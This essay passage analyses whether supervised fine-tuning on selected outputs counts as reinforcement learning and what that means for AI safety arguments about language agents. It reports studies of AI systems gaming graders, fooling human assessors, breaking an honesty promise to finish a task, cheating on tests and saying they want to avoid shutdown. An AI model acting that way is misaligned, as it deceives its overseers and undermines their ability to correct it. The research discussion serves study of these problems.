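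The post gives evidence that text-davinci-002 differs from davinci by more than the effect of a lower sampling temperature, which makes likely tokens even likelier. Raising text-davinci-002's temperature to 1.4 barely changed its answers about bugs, and at 1.9 the text became nonsense before it departed from the template. The order of its favorite numbers also had little to do with davinci's.

RLHF looked like a plausible cause because pretraining favors probabilities that match the real frequencies of words, while RL pushes a policy toward whatever scores best and tends to narrow its outputs. The post includes two cases that did involve RL. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, a policy that OpenAI had optimized too hard wrote every summary to the same template, including the typos. Paul Christiano, formerly of OpenAI, also described a model that was trained too hard to produce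 positive-sounding text and steered every story to a wedding party.

Several sources then told janus that OpenAI had not trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF. In a correction published on 19 November, janus recalls discussing these behaviors with dozens of people over several months, always attributing them to RLHF, without anyone objecting. Janus can't reconstruct how the assumption came to be accepted as fact, and found OpenAI's footnote about the "similar but slightly different" method only on the day of writing the correction. The observations still stand, but they describe a model whose known training was supervised.

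### Testing the explanation on an RLHF model

The release of text-davinci-003 made it possible to check whether RLHF made the collapse worse. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, a post from Conjecture in March 2023, compares the probabilities that the base model, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 assign to "random" numbers. With the original prompt, text-davinci-003 did not collapse onto 97. Across four prompts, two of them from janus's post, the base model did not have consistently higher entropy. The first version used davinci as the base model, until commenters pointed out that both newer models descend from code-davinci-002. The correction weakened one result, in which the base model had seemed the most collapsed, but the other results held.

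The post also revisits a case in which janus had text-davinci-002 write a short story narrated by a lawyer whom Google's chatbot LaMDA had hired. The lawyer kept walking out almost as soon as the story began, which is hard to attribute to anything in the fine-tuning data. But when davinci was given a similar opening at a low temperature, someone left in six of ten stories, and most of the others got stuck repeating themselves. The early exits may therefore come more from the story's opening than from any fine-tuning.

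Why would supervised fine-tuning narrow a model more than RL? The post's explanation is the KL penalty, which ties an RLHF model to its starting point, while ordinary fine-tuning usually has no such restraint. This is less persuasive than it sounds. In the InstructGPT recipe the penalty is for drifting from the fine-tuned model of the first stage, not from the base model, so any narrowing that had already happened there would be preserved. The penalty can also be quite weak. With a coefficient $\beta$, the policy that best balances reward against the penalty is

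$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting policy and $r$ the reward. Suppose $\pi_0$ chooses evenly among 101 numbers and the reward model happens to score 97 just 0.1 points above the others. With WebGPT's coefficient of 0.02, the weight on 97 grows by a factor of $e^5$, or about 148, and its probability rises from 1% to 60%. Real training runs usually stop well short of this optimum. Still, a KL penalty of that size doesn't rule out collapse.

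A commenter raised a different objection, that next-token entropy is the wrong thing to measure. A model could have many possible words at each step and still end every story at a wedding. In the commenter's experience with poetry, text-davinci-003 was much narrower than text-davinci-002, which was narrower than davinci. The post's author had tried to measure the similarity of whole completions but gave up when the tool rated nearly identical texts as far apart. The post also acknowledges OpenAI's GPT-4 report, in which the RLHF version's probabilities matched its accuracy less well than the base model's did.

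The comparison refutes janus's original inference that collapsed outputs were a result of RL. In the random-number example, the model without PPO collapsed and the model with it did not, so a checkpoint's behavior is poor evidence of how it was trained. The comparison can't show how RLHF affects variety in general, because the two models may differ in more than one step. OpenAI didn't publish what else text-davinci-003 went through before PPO, which might have included FeedME.

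### What FeedME may have inherited from RL

RL could still have shaped text-davinci-002 indirectly, because FeedME's training data included samples from other models. When asked which models, Leike, who co-led the InstructGPT team, replied that the samples came from "a mix of previously trained models", with probably very few from base models. Leike did not say how those earlier models had been trained. Some may have learned only from demonstrations, and others may themselves have been trained with FeedME.

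Some of the models that wrote the training responses could also have been PPO policies. Ouyang and colleagues mention that a minority of the responses their contractors compared came from PPO policies, and OpenAI says in a footnote that the models on the API in January 2022 learned from the same feedback data. If any of those PPO-written responses got a 7, text-davinci-001 probably trained on them. For text-davinci-002, the only evidence is Leike's answer.

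Supervised training on a PPO policy's outputs could pass on some of RL's effects. If the policy had acquired a habit, such as a stock way of dodging controversial questions, and labelers gave the results top marks, a model trained to reproduce them would learn the habit even if its own training used no reward model. Conjecture's post doubts that this explains text-davinci-002's mode collapse, citing text-davinci-003 as evidence that RLHF models don't generally collapse. But text-davinci-003 came out eight months later, so it is unlikely to have been the source of the copied outputs, and an earlier PPO policy could have behaved differently. How much RL influenced text-davinci-002 in this way is unknown, and outsiders can't find out without OpenAI's data.

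ReAct used text-davinci-002 in a side experiment. As far as anyone outside OpenAI knows, that model is an RLHF model only in the loose sense of the term, which covers almost any training that uses human ratings. The main experiments used PaLM, which is not an RLHF model even in the loose sense.

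## When fine-tuning on selected successes counts as reinforcement learning

FeedME, ReAct's small fine-tuned models and SayCan's picking policy all learned partly from outputs selected because they turned out well. The training was ordinary supervised learning, but scores determined which examples the model imitated, and strengthening whatever scored well sounds a lot like reinforcement learning.

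### The policy gradient with a pass-or-fail reward

In one case the two are the same. RL maximizes the expected reward $J(\theta) = \sum_\tau \pi_\theta(\tau) R(\tau)$, where the sum covers every possible run $\tau$. Since $\nabla \pi_\theta = \pi_\theta \nabla \log \pi_\theta$, the gradient is

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\big[R(\tau)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(\tau)\big]$$

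This is the policy gradient, and REINFORCE, the simplest RL algorithm of this family, follows it directly. If the reward is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, the failures contribute nothing, and the formula becomes

$$\nabla J(\theta) = Z \cdot \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\nabla \log \pi_\theta(\tau) \mid R(\tau) = 1\big]$$

where $Z$ is the success rate. The expectation on the right is the average gradient of supervised learning on the successful runs. A supervised step on successes that the model has just produced therefore points in the same direction as an RL step, and only its length differs.

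Fine-tuning on selected successes matches reinforcement learning exactly only for the first step. After that the weights have changed, so the stored successes are no longer samples from the current policy. RL methods then collect new runs or correct for the mismatch, while supervised fine-tuning usually keeps using the same examples.

Suppose a model chooses between two actions, each half the time. The first succeeds 90% of the time and the second 30%. In 100 attempts, the model succeeds about 45 times with the first action and 15 times with the second. A model that learns to reproduce these successes exactly will choose the better action 45 times out of 60, or 75% of the time. If the new model then makes its own attempts and trains on its own successes, it will choose the better action 90% of the time, and after a third round about 96%. The overall success rate rises from 60% to 75%, 84%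 and 88% over the three rounds, and approaches 90% with further rounds.

Each round triples the odds in favor of the better action, because that action succeeds three times as often. In general, if action $a$ succeeds with probability $p(a)$, then after $k$ rounds

$$\pi_k(a) \propto \pi_0(a)\, p(a)^k$$

After $k$ rounds, the policy has the same form as the one that best balances reward against a KL penalty, with $\ln p(a)$ as the reward and $1/k$ as the penalty coefficient. One round shifts the policy slightly toward actions with higher reward. Running more rounds is like weakening the penalty, so the policy approaches pure reward maximization as $k$ grows.

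One round can multiply an output's probability by at most $1/Z$, much as best-of-n selection can multiply it by at most $n$. With repetition this limit compounds. Imagine a trick that always passes the check but that the model uses only once in a million runs, while everything else it does passes half the time. After one round the trick's share is about two in a million. After 20 rounds it is roughly half of everything the model does. (This assumes enough samples for the trick to turn up in the early rounds. With a few thousand per round, it would probably never appear.)

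However, even a single round can change a weak model a good deal if the filter is strict. If success depends only on the output, a model that reproduces its successes exactly has moved $-\ln Z$ nats from where it started, where $Z$ is its original success rate. That is 0.7 nats for a success rate of 50%, but 3.2 nats for 4%, which is about as far as WebGPT's best-of-64 selection.

### STaR, a loop from 2022

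The best-known version of this loop for language models appeared in March 2022, shortly before SayCan. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR* (short for Self-Taught Reasoner), used it to teach GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, to reason in writing. One of their training questions asks where you put your grapes just before checking out, with five answers to choose from. The procedure is as follows:

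1. A prompt with about ten worked examples gets the model to write a short rationale and then an answer for every question in the training set.
2. The program keeps the rationales that led to the right answer.
3. For the questions the model got wrong, the program supplies the right answer as a hint and asks for a rationale again. If the model now reaches that answer, the program keeps the rationale and removes the hint, as though the model had found it unaided.
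4. Supervised training on everything kept produces a new model, which goes back to the first step.

The hints keep the loop from stalling. A question that the model always gets wrong produces no training examples, so without hints the model stops improving once it can't solve anything new. On addition problems without hints, the model usually had to become good at sums of one length before it made progress on the next. With hints, it learned several lengths at once, and its accuracy on two-digit sums rose from under 1% to 32% after one round. After 16 rounds, it correctly answered 89.5% of sums with up to five digits.

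On CommonsenseQA, GPT-J reached 36.6% accuracy when prompted to write rationales and 60.0% when fine-tuned to answer directly. STaR reached 68.8% without hints and 72.5% with them, close to the 73.0% of a directly fine-tuned GPT-3, a model about 30 times as large. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, STaR solved only 10.7%, compared with 5.8% for direct fine-tuning.

Zelikman and colleagues derive the same pass-or-fail gradient and describe STaR as an approximation to a policy gradient. It is an approximation because the model gives its most likely answer to each question instead of a random sample, and because training takes many steps on each batch. Rationales written with hints add a further mismatch, since the model has already seen the answer when it writes them.

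Every round also starts training from the original GPT-J rather than from the latest version. Progress still compounds because the latest version generated the new training examples. In the two-action example, restarting would not change the result.

STaR also rewards anything that passes the check, which is a familiar weakness of RL. On a question with five options, a guess is right about one time in five, even if the rationale before it is nonsense. Zelikman and colleagues found that sampling more varied rationales made the results worse, because more of the right answers came with bad reasoning. In the addition task, the written working gradually became meaningless and the model stopped improving.

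### The case for calling it RL

The idea that RL and supervised learning are closely related is much older than STaR. Eysenbach, Kumar and Gupta (2020) stated it in their title, *Reinforcement learning is supervised learning on optimized data*. Qin and Springenberg (2025) argued the converse in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*. They trace the underlying mathematics to 1997 and argue that it deserves more attention from people who train language models.

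Their argument applies to examples from any source, which they call the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The expected reward of the model under training can be written as an average over the reference policy's runs, provided each run is weighted by how much more likely the model is to produce it:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(\tau)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau)}\, R(\tau)\right]$$

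For any positive number $x$, it is true that $x \geq 1 + \ln x$. Applying this to the ratio gives

$$J(\theta) \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[R(\tau) \log \pi_\theta(\tau)\big] + \text{constant}$$

When the reward is 1 or 0, the right-hand side is, up to scale, the objective of supervised fine-tuning on the successes. This fine-tuning therefore raises a lower bound on the RL objective. The bound is exact when the model equals the reference policy and loosens as the model moves away from it.

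The bound can become loose enough to fall while the true success rate is still rising. In the example with success rates of 90% and 30%, both the bound and the true success rate start at 0.60. When the model chooses the better action 75% of the time, the bound peaks at 0.68 and the true rate is 0.75. When it chooses that action 90% of the time, the true rate rises to 0.84, but the bound falls to 0.62. Supervised training on the first batch of successes stops at 75% because its objective gets worse beyond that point, even though the reward would still go up.

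Qin and Springenberg make the same point with two actions that succeed 50% and 100% of the time. A model trained on the successes still picks the worse action a third of the time. To correct this, they weight each stored example by its probability under a recent copy of the model divided by its probability under the reference policy. In the two-action case, this mimics the effect of drawing new samples, so the model reaches the best policy without collecting any. In practice, they limit the weights because the ratios can become enormous over long texts.

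A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, trained with the weighted version on 1,000 carefully chosen reasoning traces, scored 66.7% on the 2024 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same traces scored 56.7%, or three fewer problems out of 30. *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025), which proposes a rival method, reports a smaller benefit on a much smaller Qwen model, with an average of 31.86% over five mathematics benchmarks against 30.28% for ordinary fine-tuning. On some benchmarks with Llama models, the weighted version did worse than ordinary fine-tuning.

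The mathematics is sound, but I don't think it settles what to call the practice. A Gemini model wrote the 1,000 traces, so the Qwen model was learning from another model's work, and the reference policy in the formula had to be approximated. If that is RL, so is nearly all fine-tuning on chosen examples. *GFT* (2026) goes further and rewrites plain imitation as a policy gradient. The reward is 1 if the model's output matches the demonstration exactly and 0 otherwise, and a weight of $1/\pi_\theta$ compensates for how rarely the model produces a match. On this reading, WebGPT's behavior cloning was RL too, and the term "RL" no longer distinguishes anything. The algebra is more useful for showing what would have to be added to supervised training to get the rest of RL.

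### What failures add

The pass-or-fail gradient contains no term for failures, but in practice RL algorithms usually subtract a baseline, such as the average reward, so that successes count as positive and failures as negative. For samples from the current policy, the baseline reduces noise without changing the expected gradient, because $\mathbb{E}[\nabla \log \pi_\theta] = 0$. Even without a baseline, raising the probability of successes lowers that of everything else, since probabilities must add up to 1. But once training reuses old samples, whether it lowers the probability of failures or leaves them out affects what the model learns.

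In *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of leaving out incorrect solutions. They had Llama 3 with 8 billion weights write 16 solutions to each of GSM8K's 7,473 training problems, gave each solution a reward of +1 if it was correct and −1 if it was not, and trained the model on one pass through the results. Training on the correct solutions alone, as STaR does in each round, was stable but produced a substantially less accurate model than their method, which also used the incorrect ones. Most of the difference came from problems that the model had solved rarely or never.

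Adding failures carelessly is worse than leaving them out. When Le Roux and colleagues applied the plain REINFORCE update to the stored samples, accuracy rose at first and then collapsed, until the model mostly wrote text with no recognizable answer. This happened because a log probability has no lower bound. In ordinary RL, a failure that has become unlikely stops appearing among the new samples, so training stops lowering its probability. But a stored failure stays in the dataset, and every pass lowers its probability again. Their fix multiplies the failure's update by $\pi_\theta(\tau)/\mu(\tau)$, capped at 1, where $\mu$ is the model that wrote the sample, so the update shrinks toward zero as the failure becomes less likely.

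Their analysis also places filtered fine-tuning at one end of a scale, defined by the share of the total training weight that successes carry. Subtracting a baseline $c$ from rewards of +1 and −1 changes this share. With $c = -1$, a success is worth 2 and a failure 0, so successes carry 100% of the weight, which is the same as throwing the failures away. With $c = 0.7$, a success is worth 0.3 and a failure −1.7, so successes carry 15% of the weight in a dataset with equal numbers of each. The best results came when the share was between 10% and 20%, and accuracy dropped markedly once it passed 50%. These results are for mathematics problems with answers that a program can check, and the best share might well be different for browsing or for a robot.

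Evidence on acting systems points the same way, though it is thinner. *Agent Q* (2024), which trains web agents, uses fine-tuning on filtered successes mainly as a baseline and reports that it tends to do worse than standard RL. In the simulated walking tasks that Qin and Springenberg used, imitating the best tenth of the recordings was about as good as the RL methods when the recordings came from expert policies. The best RL method did clearly better when they came from all stages of an RL run and so included many poor attempts. On one of these tasks, a one-legged hopper, it scored 95, against 79 for imitation.

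### How far the model moves

Filtered fine-tuning has no KL penalty, and *Agent Q* notes that only the number of training rounds limits how far the model moves from its starting point. The evidence suggests that supervised training often changes the model more than RL does, even though it has no reward to maximize.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2026), in *RL's Razor*, compared how much a model forgets under RL and under supervised fine-tuning. They trained Qwen 2.5 with 3 billion weights on new tasks with each method, under many settings, and measured how well each version still did at things it could do before. At the same accuracy on the new task, the RL versions had lost less of their earlier ability. They found the same pattern with robot models and in small controlled experiments.

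To find out why, Shenfeld and colleagues tried several predictors of forgetting, including how much the weights had changed and how many had changed. Only the KL divergence between the trained model and the original, measured on the new task, predicted forgetting well. Methods that learn from the model's own current samples had the smallest divergence. A supervised run that stayed close to the original should therefore forget little too.

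Suppose a question has two equally good ways of reaching the answer, and the model uses the first 90% of the time. RL would not push the model to change this split, because both ways earn the same reward. But training the model to imitate a demonstrator who always uses the second way would make the model always use it too. The resulting KL divergence from the original model would be $\ln 10$, or 2.3 nats, with no gain in accuracy.

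Training a model on its own successes would also leave the split at 90 to 10. In this respect the borderline practice should behave more like RL than imitation, as long as the model being trained wrote the samples. If a different model wrote them, the practice is imitation, and the filter only improves the quality of what the model copies. Very long training on a small set of successes can also cause drift that the idealized calculation leaves out, because the model starts to memorize those particular examples.

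### Where to draw the line

Researchers have no settled name for fine-tuning on selected successes. In *BrowserAgent*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) first trained a Qwen model on 5,300 browsing runs generated with GPT-4.1. They then sampled four answers per question from the trained model. For each question with both right and wrong answers, they kept the correct run with the most reasoning steps, and they did one more round of supervised training on these runs. They call this both "rejection" and "reinforced" fine-tuning, and present it as an alternative to complex RL. The survey *Deep Research* (2025) classifies repeated training on a model's own output as supervised fine-tuning. *CUA-Master* (2026) also trains computer-operating agents on verified runs over several rounds, restarting from the same checkpoint each time, as STaR does. It uses the name RL only for a later stage, added "to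 break through the capability plateau".

A sensible rule is to count fine-tuning on selected successes as reinforcement learning when it runs in a loop, with the model generating attempts, a reward selecting among them, and the improved model generating the next batch. Such a loop keeps moving the model toward higher reward, whatever loss function it uses. By that standard, STaR is a crude form of RL. A single round of fine-tuning on a model's own successes is one large, imprecise RL step, while a single round on another model's successes is filtered imitation. The table gives details of the three borderline cases of 2022, with STaR and InstructGPT's PPO for comparison.

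| Training | Who produced the samples | What happened to failures | Rounds | Restraint on drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO for InstructGPT | The current policy | Pushed the policy away | Many | KL penalty, clipping |
| STaR | The latest model, sometimes with a hint | Retried with a hint or dropped | Up to dozens | Restart from the original model |
| SayCan's picking policy | People (85%), earlier robot policies (15%) | Dropped | Not clear | Mostly human examples |
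| ReAct's fine-tuned models | Presumably the largest PaLM | Dropped | One | Length of training |
| FeedME | People and a mix of earlier models | Dropped | Unknown | None that OpenAI described |

SayCan's filtered episodes trained only the network that moves the robot's arm, so they don't affect the claim of "no RL on the language model." Even for the arm, "behavior cloning" is a fair description, because most of the examples came from people. That label would have become harder to defend if each new policy had collected the next batch of examples and the human share had shrunk.

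ReAct's fine-tuning run is the clearest of the three cases, and "no RL" describes it accurately. Given how badly the smaller PaLM models did with ReAct prompts, they almost certainly didn't write the trajectories they learned from, but copied a stronger model's successes in a single round. Training repeatedly on one fixed set of examples also differs greatly from RL's practice of replacing its samples as the policy changes. The case would be different if Yao and colleagues had let the fine-tuned models answer new questions and trained them on the results.

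FeedME is harder to judge. It used no PPO and no reward model, so in that sense it was not RL. But OpenAI used human ratings to select which model outputs went into the training data, so text-davinci-002 was not trained purely to imitate people. How close this came to RL depends on which earlier models wrote the samples, which outsiders don't know. If text-davinci-001 or its relatives were among them, OpenAI was running a slow version of STaR's loop, with contractors' ratings as the reward and months between rounds. Starting text-davinci-002 from a new base model wouldn't change this much, because STaR also starts each round from a model without the earlier training and carries its progress forward through the data.

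## What the absence of RL was taken to show about safety

Whether FeedME deserves the name RL might seem to matter only to specialists, but some people have drawn conclusions about safety from answers to questions like it. In its simplest form, the argument runs:

1. Some systems acted competently although nobody had used RL on the language model.
2. The most worrying goals an AI system might acquire, such as seeking reward for its own sake, come from RL.
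3. Agents that people build by prompting a language model therefore lack that source of danger.

The most developed related argument is in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, by the philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2023). The paper is about language agents, which are programs that call a language model repeatedly and keep their goals, plans and memories as ordinary sentences. Its main example is Smallville, a simulated town in which every resident is a language agent. The program gives the model a resident's important memories from the day, and the model writes a plan for the next day. One resident, Sam Moore, started a day with the goal of running in a local election, and by the end of that day everyone in town was talking about his chances.

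### Goals in plain language

Most of their case concerns how designers give a system its goal. In ordinary training, designers have to write the goal as a mathematical function, and they often get it wrong. One team wanted an agent to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside. The agent learned to flip the red brick over. With a language agent, the designer writes an instruction to put the red brick on the blue one. A model like GPT-4 has enough common sense to recognize that flipping the brick is a bad plan, so language agents "bypass the problem of reward misspecification".

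Training can also instill the wrong goal even when the reward is right. Another agent learned to open chests in a world where keys were scarce. In a world with many keys and few chests, it collected keys as if they were valuable in themselves. A language agent could read that keys are only for opening chests. Since its plans are sentences, people or weaker AI systems could also read them and stop a dangerous plan.

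Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini illustrate how much this might reduce the risk of catastrophe with estimates from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. Carlsmith put the chance that safe systems will be much harder to build than similarly capable unsafe ones at 0.4. He put the chance that some systems then meet inputs that lead them to seek power at 0.65, the chance that this permanently disempowers humanity at 0.4, and the chance that such an outcome counts as a catastrophe at 0.95. The product is about 10%. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini divide the first and third numbers by ten and halve the second, which gives 0.05%. A more cautious version halves the first and third and reduces the second by a quarter, which gives 1.9%. The two results differ by a factor of nearly 40. The multipliers are not based on any experiment, and they include a guess about how widely people will use language agents.

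Their argument differs from the three steps above in that they distrust imitation as well as RL. They want research to "focus on language agents rather than traditional RL or supervised learning agents". WebGPT's behavior-cloned browsing models would not fit that recommendation, while ReAct and the tabletop SayCan come close to it.

### Which kind of "no RL" the argument needs

ReAct on PaLM satisfies the first premise on all five questions. Whether the other systems satisfy it depends on the question, and some questions matter more for safety than others.

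Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini rely on the model's weights staying fixed while the agent operates. They argue that a model with a hidden long-term plan would have to store it in the agent's memory, where it would no longer be secret. That is a real advantage, but every frozen model has it, including one that has just finished a long RL run. If bad goals come from RL, it matters whether RL ever changed the weights, during the project or before it. A reward model that picks among finished answers also matters, because it can favor a bad answer without changing any weights. SayCan's value function is less of a concern, since it only estimated whether the robot could pick something up.

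By this standard, the agents in Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's paper don't qualify. Smallville ran on gpt-3.5-turbo, and the Lego and treasure-chest examples assume GPT-4, both of which OpenAI had trained with RLHF. Earlier in the paper, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini name RLHF as a source of misspecified reward. They describe an agent that was supposed to grasp a ball but learned to fool the human assessors by holding its arm between the ball and the camera. They also cite a 2022 finding by Perez and colleagues that language models trained with RLHF tend to be sycophantic, giving different answers depending on the user's likely views.

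GPT-4 understands the Lego instruction, so the example still works. But the argument now also requires that GPT-4's earlier training left nothing dangerous behind, and nobody can establish that by looking at the agent's design.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini consider a future model, "GPT-10", that develops goals of its own. They reply that nobody tells the model that its outputs drive an agent, so it has no incentive to mislead and wouldn't know how to steer the agent if it had one. This doesn't fit the prompts people write. A ReAct prompt consists largely of actions and their results, and LangChain's default prompt lists the available tools. A capable model could easily infer that a program will carry out what it writes.

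### Where harmful goals can come from

The faked Wikipedia reference that Nakano and colleagues worried about illustrates the second premise. If a browsing model happened to discover this trick, RL would probably reinforce it. WebGPT's reward model did not take the browsing as input, so it could not distinguish a forged source from a real one. Behavior cloning does not train a model to fake a reference this way, because no demonstrator did so.

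Nakano and colleagues nevertheless judged the actual risk to be very low. The browser could only send queries to Bing and follow existing links, and the models seemed far too weak to find a way around that. The cloned models and the RL models used the same browser, so this protection did not depend on how OpenAI trained them. Nakano and colleagues wanted a higher burden of proof before anyone connected more capable models to the web, even for training, and suggested tripwire tests to catch exploitative behavior early.

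The same paper also describes a problem that can arise without RL. The contractors judged answers by their references, which gave the models an incentive to pick references that contractors would find convincing, whether or not they were a fair sample of the evidence. Best-of-64 selection creates the same incentive. Nakano and colleagues saw early signs of the problem in WebGPT's tendency to accept a question's assumptions.

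Imitation can teach bad behavior more directly. Nakano and colleagues use the term "imitative falsehoods" for false statements that the training objective favors, such as common misconceptions. GPT-3, for example, answered that smashing a mirror brings seven years of bad luck. More data of the same kind wouldn't fix this, because the model is correctly predicting what people write. A model could pick up goals in the same way, since the web is full of real and fictional characters who lie, grab power or fight to stay alive, and a good predictor can write what they would say next.

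Perez and colleagues compared models with different amounts of RLHF, including none. Sycophancy was about as common in models that had only been pretrained as in models trained with RLHF, but more RLHF made models more likely to say that they wanted to avoid being shut down. These were answers to test questions, so they don't show what the models would have done as agents.

A user can also type a harmful goal into the prompt. The philosopher Yum has objected that making AI systems easier to align also makes them more useful to malicious people. Kirk-Giannini shares many of these concerns but replies that the paper is about a different danger, humans losing control. The two dangers are sometimes hard to separate in an agent that reads the web, since a page may contain text that the model treats as an instruction. When Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini posted their argument on the Alignment Forum,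 a commenter asked why they didn't discuss attacks on the underlying model. The commenter noted that Paul Christiano had worried about such attacks in a similar scheme, and that his proposed solutions were costly.

### How RL strengthens what is already there

Pretraining and RL can both contribute to the same bad habit. The Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection, makes this easier to see. Let $z$ be 1 for runs in which the model reasons about how the grader will score it, and 0 for all other runs. Let $R$ be 1 for runs that pass and 0 for those that fail. If training reweights the runs by their reward, the average of $z$, which is the share of runs with such reasoning, changes by

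$$\Delta \bar{z} = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(R, z)}{\bar{R}}$$

where $\bar{R}$ is the overall pass rate. Suppose 2% of runs contain this reasoning and pass 75% of the time, while the rest pass 50% of the time. One round of training raises the share to about 3%, and ten rounds raise it to 54%. If the reasoning made no difference to the pass rate, the covariance would be zero and the share would stay at 2%. If the reasoning never appeared at all, RL would have nothing to strengthen.

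*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tests the equation on a language model's features (recurring patterns in its internal activity) while RL trains the model on grade-school math. A feature's initial correlation with reward was associated with the direction RL moved it over 20 training steps, but the size of the change varied between features. The full equation has a second term for changes in the trait scores themselves, which the experiment removed by holding those scores fixed.

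On this account, the second premise blames RL too much, because pretraining can supply a tendency that RL then amplifies. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, by the research group Geodesic, uses the term "pre-RL alignment checkpoint" for the safety-relevant properties that a model brings into heavy RL from its earlier training. RL can also strengthen good behavior if the reward favors it. Sparrow, for example, was hardest to trick into breaking its rules when DeepMind combined RL with reranking.

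### Measuring reward-seeking

A model that optimizes for a high score behaves the same as one that follows its developers' intentions, as long as the grader rewards the intended behavior. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two by teaching a model that its grader rewards one behavior while its users or developers want another, then checking which behavior the model produces.

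Stating each party's preferences in the prompt doesn't work well, because a capable model may recognize a test and choose the answer it predicts the evaluators want. Højmark and colleagues instead fine-tuned the model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, internal memos and style guides. The documents describe what each party prefers but never show an AI system acting on it, so the model has no behavior to copy.

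In early trials, they described the preference of only one party, and the results were hard to interpret. A model might conclude that users must like whatever the grader likes, and follow the grader in order to please the users. So they trained two copies on opposite stories. In the first, the grader prefers some feature, such as a compact way of building lists in Python, and another authority prefers the alternative. In the second, the preferences are swapped. If the feature appears in a share $p_1$ of the first copy's outputs and a share $p_2$ of the second's, the measure is the difference in log odds:

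$$\Delta = \ln\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} - \ln\frac{p_2}{1-p_2}$$

A positive value means the model sides with the grader. Højmark and colleagues tested the method on models they had trained to please the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. In their main check, on short Python tasks, the method identified the right authority each time.

They then tested versions of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, saved during an RL run that was aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. On average across 14 coding evaluations and three matters of coding style, later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones did. The results changed comparatively little when the conflict was between two other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership. RL had apparently made the model more sensitive to graders in particular, rather than to whatever the documents contained.

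In another test, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest and could complete a coding task only by breaking that promise. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Documents: grader rewards completing the task | Documents: grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the RL run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the RL run | 87% | 9% |

In each case, OpenAI's leadership preferred the opposite of what the grader did. The early version's odds of breaking the promise were about twice as high in the first condition as in the second, and the late version's were about 68 times as high. The late version already broke the promise at about the same rate before it saw the documents about task completion, so those documents didn't make it less honest. Its behavior changed when it learned that the grader rewards honesty.

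Training a model to cheat on tests had a similar effect. In gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, the average shift toward the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points after such training. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's evidence from Claude Fable 5. The model's internal distinction between environments that are easy and hard to cheat in grew during training, and steering the model away from its representation of the grader lowered its training reward.

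This is good evidence that RL can increase reward-seeking, but the o3 comparison only covers versions with less and more RL. Without a version that had no RL, it can't show that RL is the only source of reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the coding tasks they tested, and safety training might change the result.

In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after its RL stage, but did not find the effect. This was a project for a training course, and a single negative result doesn't refute the o3 finding. But it compares the same model before and after RL, which is the comparison the second premise needs. The effect may have been absent because Olmo's RL stage was too short or too narrow, or because the model was not capable enough to learn much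 about graders.

The variety of training tasks may also matter. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to develop the hypothesis that more diverse RL makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. Training reinforces a trick that helps with one kind of task only when that task comes up, whereas working out what the grader checks can help on almost any task. In the toy model, reasoning about reward takes over once training is diverse enough, even if it is very rare at first. Each halving of its initial probability multiplies the diversity needed by a roughly constant factor. If this holds for real models, RL on a wide mix of browsing, coding and office tasks would be riskier in this respect than an equally long run on WebGPT's questions. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, Apollo Research, 2026) presents a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures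 make a trait more common, which could help test such hypotheses.

### The pressure toward RL

Years before these systems existed, the pseudonymous writer Gwern argued that AI developers would not stay away from RL for long. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay from 2016 with later updates, answers Holden Karnofsky's proposal that advanced AI could work like Google Maps, which suggests routes and leaves the driving to people. Gwern's first objection is economic. If a person accounts for half the delay in a trading system, improving the software can at most double the system's speed, so there is a strong incentive to remove the person. The second objection is that acting makes a system more intelligent, because it can choose which data to learn from and which experiments to run. An agent can also choose not to act, so with enough training it should do at least as well as a tool.

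The systems of 2022 fit only part of this argument. Gwern describes agents that act and also learn by RL, whereas ReAct acted without RL. Gwern's reply is that GPT-3 could already imitate agents and that imitation learning is a form of RL too. On that definition, every language model learned by RL, including ReAct's, so the claim no longer predicts anything about training. Gwern also remarks that RL is a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch but the least bad way to learn to control something complex. That remark has held up better, since developers used pretraining for general knowledge and later turned to RL to improve control.

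Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini anticipated that if language agents did worse than RL agents, there would be incentives to invest more in RL. They suggested adding RL modules for narrow skills while keeping the planning in language. SayCan's kitchen robot already had a limited version of this. For language agents in general, though, developers applied RL to the language model itself. The large gains that Feng and colleagues measured over ReAct prompting help explain why.

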